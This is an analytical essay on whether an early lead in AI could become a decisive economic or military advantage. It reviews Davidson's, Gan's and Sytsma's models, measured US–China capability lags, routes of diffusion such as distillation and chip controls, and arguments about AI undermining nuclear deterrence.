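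A single company would find this harder. Davidson puts the rest of the world's physical capital, such as factories and machines, at about $400 trillion. If a company owned $1 trillion of machines that could build copies of themselves, nine doublings would give it $512 trillion. If it had only nine months before competitors matched its AI, its machines would have to double every month. Davidson originally estimated that doubling would take about a year soon after AI reaches human level, so nine doublings would take about nine years. He later revised the essay to say that the company might have far better AI by then, so faster doubling was more plausible than he had thought. He still considers it unlikely that a company would outgrow the world.

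### Who has the AI that does the copying?

In the comments under Davidson's essay, Kokotajlo disagreed that blocking diffusion would take a large, coordinated effort. He repeated his argument that leaks and imitation happen at human speed, so copies of a fast-moving leader's products would be obsolete by the time they were ready.

Davidson asked why AI would speed up invention more than copying, when copiers have a finished product to learn from. Davidson and Kokotajlo were imagining different situations. Davidson assumed that other countries would also have powerful AI, either their own or rented from the leader. Kokotajlo imagined that one country would have superintelligence while the others had far weaker AI, for at least some months.

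Kokotajlo used *AI 2027*, a scenario he helped write, to show how much a few months might matter. In it, when AI makes the leader's research 100 times faster, a project six months behind still has AI that is worse at research than the best humans. Davidson accepted that a country such as Germany might then be unable to copy American products in time, even with help from Chinese AI. But he expected AI to eventually stop improving through better software alone. Other countries could then get AI about as good as the leader's, and might have years to catch up while robots and factories were still multiplying. Kokotajlo thought robots and factories would start multiplying before the software gains ended, so by the time other countries had comparable AI, the leader might already own more than half of the machinery that mattered for further growth.

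They also disagreed about how much the leader would have to pay for help. Davidson pointed out that ASML could wait six months and work with the runner-up, so it could demand a large share of the profits. Kokotajlo replied that a superintelligent AI could help the leader buy ASML, lure away its staff, or persuade its suppliers to switch sides. Davidson expected replacing ASML this way to still take months. He thought Kokotajlo's strongest argument was that the leader might sabotage every other AI project for years, leaving ASML with no runner-up to wait for. If he is right, even the case for a lead that grows easily relies partly on holding rivals back.

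*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), a paper about agreements to pause AI development, includes a model of a leader and a follower that can help quantify the opposing effects of speed and diffusion. The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, which closes about a tenth of the capability gap each month. The follower starts six months behind, when diffusion accounts for 81% of its progress. If the leader stops, the follower takes 12 months to catch up, because diffusion slows as the gap shrinks.

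On Gan's figures, a leader that keeps going at full speed at first advances about 1.6 times as fast as the follower, so the capability gap widens even though the follower gets 81% of its progress from the leader. Substantial diffusion is not enough to shrink a lead if the leader is moving quickly. But these numbers are illustrative rather than measured. Gan took the 12-month catch-up time from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and calculated the 81% as the amount of diffusion that would produce it.

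### RAND's model of a leader and a follower

Davidson's equation has one feedback loop, in which output produces more output. In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a study for the American research organisation RAND, Sytsma (2026) models several loops at once and asks whether any could make a temporary lead last.

The study is titled after its result, a *decisive economic advantage*. This is a situation in which economic feedback makes an early AI lead grow until nothing the follower could feasibly do would restore the balance in time to matter. It is narrower than a decisive strategic advantage. Sytsma stresses that a richer bloc can't necessarily coerce a poorer one, and that even a decisive economic advantage need not be permanent.

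His model follows three gaps between two blocs of countries:

- the technology gap, *x*, in how good their AI and other technology is
- the deployment gap, *z*, in how widely they use AI in their economies
- the hardware gap, *h*, in how much computing capacity they have to run it

Each gap is the logarithm of a ratio. A gap of 0 means the blocs are equal, 0.7 means the leader has about twice as much, and 4.6 means a hundred times as much. The leader begins with an outside advantage in all three, which lasts 3 to 24 months and then fades. After that, the outcome depends on how the gaps affect themselves and one another.

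| Symbol | What it measures | Values tried |
|---|---|---|
| λx | How fast the technology gap shrinks (if negative) or feeds its own growth (if positive) | −0.30 to 0.50 |
| λz | How fast the deployment gap shrinks | −0.36 to −0.09 |
| λh | How fast the hardware gap shrinks | −0.37 to −0.10 |
| β | How much wider use of AI improves technology, for example by providing data | 0 to 1 |
| ρ | How much better technology leads to wider use | 0 to 1 |
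| μ | How much extra income leads to extra hardware | 0.003 to 0.1 |

All these rates are per year. If λx is −0.14 and nothing else affects technology, diffusion halves the technology gap in about five years. If λx is positive, better AI helps the leader improve its AI faster than others can copy it, which is Sytsma's version of an intelligence explosion.

When both blocs have ample hardware, only two equations matter:

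d*x*/d*t* = λx × *x* + β × *z*

d*z*/d*t* = ρ × *x* + λz × *z*

Suppose there is no intelligence explosion, so that λx and λz are both negative and each gap would close if left alone. A technology gap of 1 adds ρ to the deployment gap each year, while the deployment gap loses a fraction |λz| of itself (the bars mean the size of the number without its minus sign). The gains and losses balance when the deployment gap is ρ/|λz|. A deployment gap of that size adds βρ/|λz| to the technology gap each year, while diffusion removes |λx|. The technology gap therefore grows if

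βρ > λxλz

The product on the right is positive because both its factors are negative. If the inequality holds, even a tiny initial lead grows without limit in the model, although technology keeps spreading to the follower. The leader's AI is better, so people use it more, and that use improves it further. Sytsma calls this loop the *development flywheel*.

He gives example values for several possible futures. In his "development flywheel" case, β and ρ are both 0.9, and λx and λz are both −0.2. The left side of the inequality is 0.81 and the right side is 0.04, so the lead grows. With ample hardware, a leader that started 10% ahead in both technology and deployment would be more than 20 times ahead in each after five years. In his "scaling wall" case, AI stops improving much and advantages erode quickly. With β at 0.05, ρ at 0.1, and λx and λz both at −0.25, the left side is 0.005 and the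 right side is 0.0625, so the lead fades away.

### When there are not enough chips

A bloc can't use AI more widely than its chips, data centres and electricity allow. In Sytsma's model, when the deployment gap outgrows the hardware gap, only the AI that the leader can run improves its technology. Better technology then leads to wider use only by raising income, some of which has to be spent on hardware.

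If investment also responds quickly to new opportunities, the condition for a growing lead becomes

βμ > λx(λh + μ)

The reinvestment rate μ replaces ρ on the left. It also appears on the right because hardware raises income, which pays for more hardware. The hardware gap therefore erodes more slowly than it would with λh alone.

Scarce hardware can stop a lead from growing. In Sytsma's "stable gap" case, β is 0.2, ρ is 0.4, μ is 0.05, and all three erosion rates are −0.15. With ample hardware, βρ would be 0.08, which exceeds 0.0225, so the lead would grow. With scarce hardware, the corresponding values are 0.01 and 0.015, so the lead stays bounded and eventually shrinks. Even then, the gap would take about 30 years to halve, which would give the leader time to make substantial use of it.

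The development flywheel case passes the test even with scarce hardware, by 0.09 to 0.02, because the leader reinvests more and learns more from using its AI. With ample hardware, the gaps, measured as logarithms, double about once a year. The shortage slows this to about once every four and a half years.

Sytsma calls this second loop a hardware moat. The leader earns more and buys more computing capacity, and the follower can't afford to keep up even if it understands the technology perfectly. In his summary of the study, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, he suggests that China could gain an advantage this way without having the best AI, since it has shown it can build infrastructure and deploy technology on a huge scale.

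Slow investment gives the follower more time, but doesn't reliably keep the follower from falling further behind. When hardware is ample, slow investment delays the growth of the income gap but doesn't change whether the technology gap grows.

### What the simulations found

Nobody knows the true values of most of these quantities, so Sytsma drew them at random from the ranges in the table and ran the model 4,000 times. He divided the runs equally among four lengths of early advantage and two speeds of investment, and followed each run for 20 simulated years. He counted how often the leader's income per person reached 100 times the follower's. If the blocs start equal, reaching that ratio requires the leader to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower for two decades.

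| Length of early advantage | Lead fades (fast investment) | Lead fades (slow investment) | Hundredfold gap (fast investment) | Hundredfold gap (slow investment) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20% | 24% | 46% | 39% |
| 6 months | 20% | 22% | 53% | 45% |
| 12 months | 21% | 20% | 57% | 46% |
| 24 months | 22% | 20% | 62% | 58% |

Overall, the lead grew in about 79% of the runs and reached a hundredfold gap in about half of them. A longer early advantage made very large gaps more common but hardly affected how often the lead faded, because whether a lead fades depends on the feedback, not the leader's starting position.

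In the remaining runs, more than a quarter of the total, the lead was growing but was still less than a hundredfold after 20 years. Sytsma reports that the leader's income in these runs averaged only about 1.3 times the follower's. The United States already has a much larger lead than that over most countries. A lead can therefore be growing in the mathematical sense but remain too small to matter for decades.

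Of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 1,942 involved an intelligence explosion, in which the technology gap fed its own growth. Another 80 came from the hardware moat and only two from the development flywheel. Flywheel runs were rare partly because a leader that deployed AI quickly usually ran short of hardware, so reinvestment became the main cause of growth. According to Sytsma's summary, the median time to a hundredfold gap was about 10 years with an intelligence explosion, though some runs took only three, and about 14.5 years without one.

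### Whether the follower could stop it

Sytsma also took the runs that led to a hundredfold gap, restarted them from the point where the leader's income was five times the follower's, and let the follower respond. He tried two policies. In the first, denial aimed at the leader, the follower and its partners restrict the leader's access to advanced chips and make it harder for the leader to turn income into hardware. The second, which he calls *ecosystem containment*, uses technical standards, procurement rules and similar measures to keep the leader's AI out of other countries' markets.

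| Follower's policy | Hundredfold gaps avoided, with an intelligence explosion | Hundredfold gaps avoided, without one |
|---|---|---|
| Weak denial | 3% | 30% |
| Medium denial | 6% | 68% |
| Strong denial | 12% | 93% |
| Strong containment | 1% | 19% |

Denial works badly against an intelligence explosion because it barely reduces the main source of growth. The strong version lowers λx by 0.06, for example from 0.30 to 0.24, so the technology gap still reinforces its own growth. In intelligence-explosion runs where strong denial failed to prevent a hundredfold gap, it delayed the gap by only about 1.3 years on average. The same policy often changes the outcome against a hardware moat, because the feedback is already weaker and a modest change can push it below the threshold.

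Sytsma concludes that acting early matters more than acting forcefully. The results for intelligence explosions partly support this: strong denial prevented about 25% of hundredfold gaps when the follower acted early, twice as many as when it waited until the gap was fivefold. In the runs without an explosion, though, force mattered a great deal. When denial began at a fivefold gap, strong denial succeeded three times as often as weak denial, and Sytsma notes that the success of strong denial hardly changed across the earlier starting points. These percentages come from only about 80 runs.

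Sytsma simply changes the numbers in the model once the income gap reaches the chosen size. A real follower would have to notice the danger and withhold supplies that the leader couldn't replace, and it would probably need help from countries that the model leaves out.

### How much the ranges decide

The proportion of runs in which the lead grows mostly reflects the ranges from which Sytsma drew his values, so it is a poor estimate of the probability that a lead would grow. He drew λx evenly between −0.30 and 0.50, so about five-eighths of the runs had an intelligence explosion from the start. Given his other ranges, the lead always grows in those runs, and they make up roughly four-fifths of all the runs in which it grew.

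Hundredfold gaps are much rarer if there is no intelligence explosion. About 1,500 of the 4,000 runs should have had a negative λx, and only 82 of those (about 5%) reached a hundredfold gap. This figure is more relevant than the overall figure of half for anyone who doubts that AI will improve itself faster than others can copy it.

Even the results without an explosion depend on β and ρ, the strengths of the flywheel. Sytsma says that these effects are "entirely without empirical precedent", and draws both evenly between 0 and 1. If both gaps erode at about 22% a year, the product of the erosion rates, λxλz, is 0.05, and βρ exceeds it in about 80% of draws. At the fastest erosion he allows, βρ is still larger in about 65% of draws. If he had drawn β and ρ from between 0 and 0.2, which would be no less consistent with the evidence, βρ could not have exceeded 0.04. Scarce hardware then reduces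 the number of leads that grow, but the starting assumptions strongly favour the flywheel.

When Sytsma changed key values in his example cases by 20%, the type of outcome almost never changed, and counting fiftyfold gaps instead of hundredfold ones made little difference. These checks show that the examples don't depend on finely tuned numbers, but not that the ranges of values are realistic.

The highest values of λx are also much more extreme than the evidence behind them. Sytsma derives the upper limit of about 0.5 a year by assuming that automation makes the leader's progress in AI software four times faster, that half of this progress matters for technology in general, and that a quarter of the extra speed remains after diffusion. But this calculation gives the amount added to the logarithm of the technology ratio each year, whereas λx is the rate at which that logarithm grows exponentially.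 Suppose the leader's technology starts out 1.65 times as good as the follower's, which is a logarithm of 0.5. After ten years, the ratio is about 245 if the logarithm rises by 0.5 each year, but about 10³² if it compounds at a rate of 0.5, which has no sensible meaning.

The model also keeps every rate constant however large the gap becomes. In reality, a follower that is far behind has more to copy and more reason to copy it. Sytsma notes that if catching up became easier as the gap grew, leads would grow less often, and those that did would level off, though at a very large size. But constant rates could also understate a lead if a follower that fell far enough behind could no longer imitate at all, as Bostrom suggested with his cyclists.

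Another strong assumption is that AI can replace human workers in every task. As long as people remain important to production, extra AI adds less to output, which weakens the feedback from deployment to income. Sytsma shows in an appendix that a decisive economic advantage is still possible in that case, though the timing may change. He also assumes that the AI works reliably and stays under human control.

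Size matters much less in Sytsma's model than in Davidson's. Sytsma's compares income per person, so a small country could reach a hundredfold gap over a bloc with 50 times its population and still produce only twice as much in total. The model also leaves out alliances and trade in goods, so it can't show whether everyone else could keep up by banding together. Sytsma warns that his results describe competition under idealised conditions and are not forecasts.

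The speed of diffusion may be the most important number to get right. Sytsma's fastest rate, 0.30 a year, would halve a technology gap in a little over two years. Gan's rate of about a tenth a month, or nearly 1.3 a year, is more than four times as fast and would halve the gap in about six and a half months. Sytsma based his range on studies of how quickly ordinary research loses its value, which usually assume about 15% a year.

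If the deployment gap erodes at 20% a year and hardware is ample, the flywheel would win in about 86% of random draws of β and ρ with Sytsma's midpoint rate of diffusion, but in about 40% with Gan's rate. The two models measure technology differently, so the rates aren't strictly comparable, and neither comes from measuring how quickly AI developers catch up with one another.

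## How long do leads in frontier AI last today?

Gan and Sytsma had to assume how quickly a follower catches up, but several organisations have now tried to measure it. They find that a single AI model usually stays in first place for weeks, while the best Chinese models have mostly trailed the best American ones by four to eight months.

### How often first place changes hands

The research institute Epoch AI combines models' results on many benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 topped the index for about a year after its release in March 2023. The second-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the lead has changed hands 17 times since Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024, and the median stay at the top was about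 seven weeks.

These figures are for models, and a model can lose its place to a newer one from the same company. GPT-5.5 Pro, for example, outscored GPT-5.4 Pro, which OpenAI had released seven weeks earlier. Epoch AI scored the two models at 159.4 and 157.7, with an uncertainty range of more than ten points for each. The turnover is therefore good evidence that several companies are close together, but it doesn't reliably show which one is ahead in any given week.

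All these companies are American. Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier since 2023 had come from the United States, and that Chinese models had trailed by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. A company trying to dominate would have rivals a few weeks behind it, but the US government would start with a lead of months if it could direct all the country's AI companies.

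### How far behind the followers are

Most recent studies of the longer gap look at *open-weight* models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. The leading American models are closed, so customers can use them only through services the developer controls. Since the strongest open-weight models come from Chinese companies, the gap between open and closed models is roughly the gap between Chinese and American models.

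In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models were four months behind the leading models. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the model then leading was not significantly better. To test significance, Epoch recalculated the scores many times from random resamples of the benchmark results. An open-weight model counted as having caught up if it scored higher than the leading model in at least 5% of the resamples.

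This test favors the follower. If Epoch had required the open-weight model to have the higher score, the average lag would have been six months. The average score gap was 8 points, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out eight and a half months apart. This gap also suggests a lag of more than four months.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) uses a method from educational testing. It treats models as students and benchmark tasks as exam questions, then estimates an ability θ for each model and a difficulty δ for each task such that

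probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model from April 2026, and concluded that it was about as capable as GPT-5, which was then eight months old. DeepSeek's own figures implied a lag of about two months. CAISI gave V4 Pro 800 points and GPT-5.5 1,260, on a scale where every 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. On a task that V4 Pro would fail half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

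Much of this disagreement comes from the choice of tests. On one set of mathematics problems, DeepSeek scored 97% and GPT-5.5 scored 100%, but a test can't reveal much of a gap when both models get nearly full marks. On a programming test that CAISI had kept private, DeepSeek scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Developers can tune their models for public tests, and *How far behind are open models?* (a LessWrong post) found that such tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. The post also warns that testing can overstate the gap, because testers often run open models through outside services that may degrade them. CAISI avoided this problem by running DeepSeek on cloud computers it had set up itself.

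*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, compares models on one dangerous skill, attacking computer systems. AISI gave models 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and also tested them in simulated networks, including one where a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2, released in June by the Chinese company Z.ai (also called Zhipu), did about as well on the short tasks as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was four months older. In the simulated network, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it rests on fewer tests and a model may stall from lack of persistence or lack of skill.

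| Measured by | Follower | Skills tested | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese models since 2023 | Overall | 7 months on average |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight models, January to May 2026 | Overall | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | Overall | About 8 months |
| AISI | Two open-weight models, spring 2026 | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |

Later estimates fall in the same range. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model was about six months behind overall and four in cyber. In October, its successor, GLM-5.3, trailed by six to seven months in cyber, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

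The studies disagree on whether the lag is growing. AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025, so by its tests the followers have since narrowed the gap. Epoch's average rose slightly, from three months to four. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* contrasts the widening gap in CAISI's results with an index from the company Artificial Analysis, in which the gap has stayed roughly constant. The article adds that CAISI probably has a political agenda. The safest reading is that Chinese developers have advanced about as fast as American ones for three years.

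### Why a short lag can hide a large gap

A lag of four months means that followers' best model matches a leading model from four months ago. Matching today's best model may take them longer, because the leader may have made a large jump since. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) gives an example from June. GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis index, level with a closed model released 3.4 months earlier, but by then Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 60.

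After such a jump, the measured lag grows by only one day per day until a follower matches the new model, so if a leader pulled away for good, these statistics would take months to show it clearly. AISI says its own result has a similar limit, because it can't predict whether open-weight models will repeat the jumps in cyber ability that AISI saw in Anthropic's Mythos Preview and in GPT-5.5 in April 2026.

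Moonshot, another Chinese company, released its Kimi K3 model in July, and the first results were mixed. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports that Kimi K3 became the first Chinese model to top a widely watched coding leaderboard run by the company Arena. AISI and CAISI then tested its ability to exploit 41 flaws in the software behind Google's Chrome browser. It scored 32%, against 76% for the leading American models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The American models gained full control of the target in 20 of the 41 tasks, and Kimi K3 in none. In the 32-step network attack, however, Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps, up from 11 for GLM-5.2, and completed the attack once in ten attempts. CAISI cautions that its overall cyber rating for Kimi K3 is less certain than the others because it comes from the browser test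 alone.

### How capabilities reach the followers

The easiest way for a lab to acquire a method is to read about it. DeepSeek published the design of its V3 model in December 2024, and Moonshot used a very similar design for Kimi K2, released in July 2025. Publication helps followers keep up with one another as well as with the leader, so a leader that stops publishing will still face rivals who share their work with one another.

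Researchers also take their experience with them when they change jobs. In the summer of 2025, Meta hired researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic for a new laboratory and made Shengjia Zhao, one of the creators of ChatGPT, its chief scientist. The laboratory released its first model, Muse Spark, in April 2026. Epoch scored it at 155.1, almost level with the 155.3 of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which had come out two months earlier. The new staff don't account for all of this progress, because Meta was also spending enormous sums on computing power.

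A follower can learn from a rival's model without hiring anyone. In *distillation*, a developer asks a strong, expensive model many questions and trains a weaker model on the answers. The strong model has to solve each problem only once, because the developer can reuse the solution. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found that the practice had spread from academic experiments into mainstream industry (*China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, The Straits Times). Chinese companies have developed software to automate it.

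In September 2026, Anthropic said it had linked nearly 200 million exchanges with its Claude models to suspected distillation by Chinese developers, including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai. This is Anthropic's own count, and the company benefits from restrictions on its competitors. Moonshot denies that Kimi K3's gains came from distillation and attributes them to changes in the model's architecture. Distillation can transfer selected skills to a smaller model but can't reproduce everything the larger one can do, and the follower still needs advanced computing power. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 did so much worse on difficult exploits than on more familiar tasks.

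A rival could also steal a model's weights, the file that stores its skills. The theft might never become public, since neither the thief nor the victim has much reason to announce it. The best-documented recent theft of AI secrets involved hardware. In January 2026, a San Francisco jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. He had taken thousands of pages about the chips and software in Google's AI data centres while secretly working with Chinese companies. Documents like these could help a rival build the computers for AI, but the rival would still have to train a model.

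An announcement can also give rivals a hint, as Forethought suggested about OpenAI's o1. OpenAI previewed the model in September 2024 but kept its methods secret. A little over four months later, in January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, which reasoned at length in a similar way. Epoch describes R1 as a rival to o1 at a thirtieth of the cost. Nobody can say how much of this success came from the hint, because DeepSeek had strong researchers of its own and OpenAI also accused it of distillation.

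### What slows them down

The main obstacle for Chinese developers is a shortage of computing power. The United States has restricted sales of its most advanced AI chips to China since 2022, and China can't easily make equivalents without the chipmaking machines that ASML is not allowed to sell it. According to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*, Huawei's forthcoming Ascend 950DT chip has a peak speed of 2 quadrillion low-precision operations a second. Nvidia's R200 reaches 50 quadrillion when running a trained model. Huawei could make up for slower chips by supplying more of them, but only if China's factories could produce enough.

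For several years, this disadvantage did not produce a comparable gap in capability. Epoch estimates that OpenAI used about 11 times as much computation to train GPT-5 as Moonshot used for Kimi K2.5. Yet Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored almost as well (148.2 against 150). The estimate for GPT-5 is speculative, but even if it is several times too high, Moonshot got a similar result with far less computation. Later developers benefit from better methods, and perhaps from the leader's outputs. The chip controls may still have had an effect, since Chinese companies with unlimited chips might have caught up or gone ahead.

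Chinese developers had also been renting American chips in data centres outside China. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for many of these arrangements. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) reports that some existing providers have until 17 February 2027 to get permission to continue.

Early reports suggest that the pressure is slowing Chinese developers. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters story in The Business Times based on unnamed sources, says that Z.ai missed its November target for GLM-5.5 and may now release it in the first quarter of 2027 or later. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from about six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power.

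Longer intervals between releases would increase a company's average lag even if each new model were as close to the frontier at release as earlier ones were. Suppose a company's model is four months behind on the day of its release. With six months between releases, the company is ten months behind just before the next one and seven months behind on average. With a year between releases, the average is ten months. The lag for China as a whole would grow less, because other Chinese companies release models in between.

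The new chip rule can't explain the whole delay at Z.ai. GLM-5.5 was due the month the rule took effect, and one of Reuters' sources blamed the delay partly on American companies' safeguards against distillation. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that he expected blocking distillation to hurt sooner than limits on computing power, because developers use other models' outputs mainly to refine a model they have already trained. Limits on computing power matter more for the next flagship, because building its basic abilities takes a very large training run.

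Chinese companies are already adapting. Moonshot is looking for computing power in Europe and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers. Z.ai and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei. In late November, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which the company says matches models three or four times its size. Paul Triolo, a consultant who follows the Chinese technology industry, told VOA that 2027 would be critical for finding out whether Chinese hardware can sustain long training runs at the level of the leading Western developers.

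Tom's Hardware estimates that the Chinese lag could grow to nine months, but doesn't explain how it got this figure. It also reports that the best American model now scores 65 on the Artificial Analysis index and the best Chinese one 47. This 18-point gap isn't comparable to the nine-point gap that yaroslavvb found in June, because Artificial Analysis has changed its tests since then.

All the measured lags come from a period when followers could read papers, query the leader's models and rent its country's chips. These lags can't show how long a rival would take to catch up if a leader closed off those routes. The new restrictions are a partial test, and the results should start to appear in 2027.

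### Models that outsiders cannot use

Epoch acknowledges that it can score only models with enough public benchmark results, and that leading laboratories don't always release their best models. For example, its database lists Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician of May 2026 as unreleased and gives it no score.

In April 2026, Anthropic offered Mythos Preview only to selected organisations because of its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. In CAISI's browser test, Mythos Preview scored 57%, against 41% for GPT-5.5, the best publicly available model in the comparison, and 21% for GLM-5.2. Anyone who looked only at public models would have underestimated the American lead in this skill by almost half. On CAISI's other main cyber test, however, Mythos Preview scored 66%, below GPT-5.5's 71%.

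A government laboratory could measure Mythos Preview, but no outside comparison would include a model that a company kept secret. Competition discourages companies from keeping a model secret for long. When the median model spends only seven weeks at the top, one held back for six months may be ordinary by the time it reaches customers. It also earns nothing in the meantime, which was Christiano's objection to hoarding. Followers may have unreleased models too, so the true gap could be smaller or larger than the gap between released models.

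### Whether AI is speeding up the leaders' research

If progress accelerates, a follower that stays the same number of months behind falls further behind in capability. Judging by GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, the frontier has recently advanced roughly 12 points a year on Epoch's index, so a follower six months behind is about 6 points behind. If progress became twice as fast, the same six-month lag would be a gap of 12 points.

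Nobody has established how large a gap would be decisive. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has argued that democracies can safely slow AI development only by as much as their lead over China. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough. None had a clear answer, and the policies they favoured implied that a larger lead was always better.

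The best public figures on AI-driven research come from AI companies. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February, though people still supervise this work. The figure is self-reported, and Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of the work Claude led.

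Despite this rapid rise, Anthropic found no sustained twofold acceleration in its progress. The two results are compatible. If Claude did its 26% of the work instantly and the other 74% took as long as before, research would go about 1.35 times as fast (1 divided by 0.74). To double the speed this way, AI would have to halve the time research takes. Claude presumably also speeds up work that people lead, so 1.35 is not an upper limit. But new ideas also need experiments, and experiments need computing power that an AI researcher can't supply.

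Even a twofold speed-up would fall far short of the speeds in Kokotajlo's argument. If a leader six months ahead worked twice as fast as its rival for a year, its lead would grow to 18 months of ordinary progress, compared with the 30 years that Kokotajlo thought decisive. The leader would also need to be the only one with the speed-up. But The Decoder notes that Chinese developers, as well as OpenAI and Anthropic, say their own models are already accelerating their research.

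## Could a technologically weaker rival still resist?

Even 30 years of extra progress might not let a leader dominate a nuclear-armed rival. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, and American conventional forces are much stronger, but the United States still can't force Russia to give way on matters the Russian government considers vital. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace gave this example in a November 2025 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours.

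Winter-Levy says that nuclear weapons replace the balance of power with a "balance of nerves". The outcome of a dispute depends less on who has the stronger army than on who is more willing to risk nuclear war. A government that expects to lose its independence has a strong reason to take that risk. Nuclear weapons should therefore protect a weaker state best against demands that threaten its independence, as a would-be singleton's would.

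This protection comes from second-strike capability, which depends less on how many weapons a state owns than on how many would survive an attack. States therefore hide their weapons, move them or put them in hardened silos. The United States keeps nuclear weapons on land, on submarines and on bombers. Britain relies on submarines alone, while Russia and China also move missiles around on trucks.

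### What it would take to disarm a nuclear power

Nikita Lalwani, who took part in the same interview and used to work on technology policy at the White House, describes three ways to overcome a second-strike capability. A leader could find and destroy all of the rival's weapons, disable the networks that carry the order to launch, or build missile defences that stop whatever the rival fires. A leader would probably combine these, since missile defences would have fewer missiles to stop if an attack had already destroyed most of them.

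Submarines are the hardest weapons to find. They patrol tens of millions of square miles of ocean. Radar barely penetrates seawater, and listening for submarines is difficult because the sea is noisy and distorts sound. Modern submarines are so quiet that they have occasionally collided because neither crew heard the other. AI might help the leader detect them by combining faint signals from many kinds of sensor, but the leader would have to find every submarine at the same moment.

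Suppose a rival has ten submarines at sea and the leader has a 95% chance of destroying each one. If the outcomes are independent, the leader destroys all ten only 60% of the time. Even at 99% each, at least one submarine survives about 10% of the time. Winter-Levy says a single submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads. A missile defence with a 99% chance of stopping each of those 200 would still let two through on average, and would have a 13% chance of stopping them all.

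The Cold War shows that a stronger power may gain little from being able to track only some of a rival's weapons. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was sometimes very good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open Atlantic. But the Soviet Union also had missiles on land, and the United States never gained the power to disarm it.

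### The case that superintelligence could do it

In his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be decisive even against a nuclear power. He compares this to the 1991 Gulf War, in which he thinks the American-led coalition's military technology was 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's. The ground war lasted 100 hours. By his figures, the coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost at least 20,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. He expects billions of automated scientists to produce a similar technological lead within a few years.

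The comparison supports Kokotajlo's guess that 30 years of progress is enough to defeat an army, but technology may not fully explain the result. The military scholar Stephen Biddle argued in 1996 that the losses were so one-sided because Iraqi troops also made serious mistakes, which the coalition's weapons allowed it to exploit. More importantly for a would-be singleton, Iraq had no nuclear weapons, so its defeat doesn't show that the same lead would be enough against a rival that had them.

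Aschenbrenner expects better sensors to find even the quietest of today's nuclear-armed submarines, and swarms of tiny drones to sabotage nuclear weapons on land. He argues that if robots could build more robots and factories, the leader could also make thousands of interceptors for each enemy missile. He adds that AI might discover methods nobody has imagined. He thinks a lead of only months might be enough in a very fast intelligence explosion.

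To show how good missile defence can already be, he cites Iran's April 2024 attack on Israel, in which he says the defenders stopped 99% of about 300 missiles. More than half of those weapons were in fact slow drones. Even if all 300 had been missiles, a 1% failure rate would have let three through. Israel could easily survive that many conventional explosions, but it would have been a catastrophe if the warheads had been nuclear.

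Aschenbrenner concedes that nobody knows the limits of science or how many practical obstacles could slow a leader down. He doesn't show that any particular method would find every weapon, so his argument is best read as a claim about what might become possible after decades of progress.

Pimpale (2026) makes a more detailed argument in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*. He thinks cost is the main thing that has prevented a disarming attack. If an attacker can build a missile for $1 million and the defender needs a $10 million interceptor to stop it, the defender will run out of money first. Pimpale expects AI to cut the leader's costs of developing and making military hardware about tenfold by the mid-2030s. The leader could then afford enough satellites, underwater drones and space-based interceptors to make a disarming attack realistic. The rival could build more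 missiles and submarines, but each might cost more to build than the leader would spend to counter it.

His numbers don't quite support this result. A tenfold saving would cut the interceptor's price to $1 million, the same as the missile's. The $100,000 interceptor he uses to show the advantage reversing would require a hundredfold saving.

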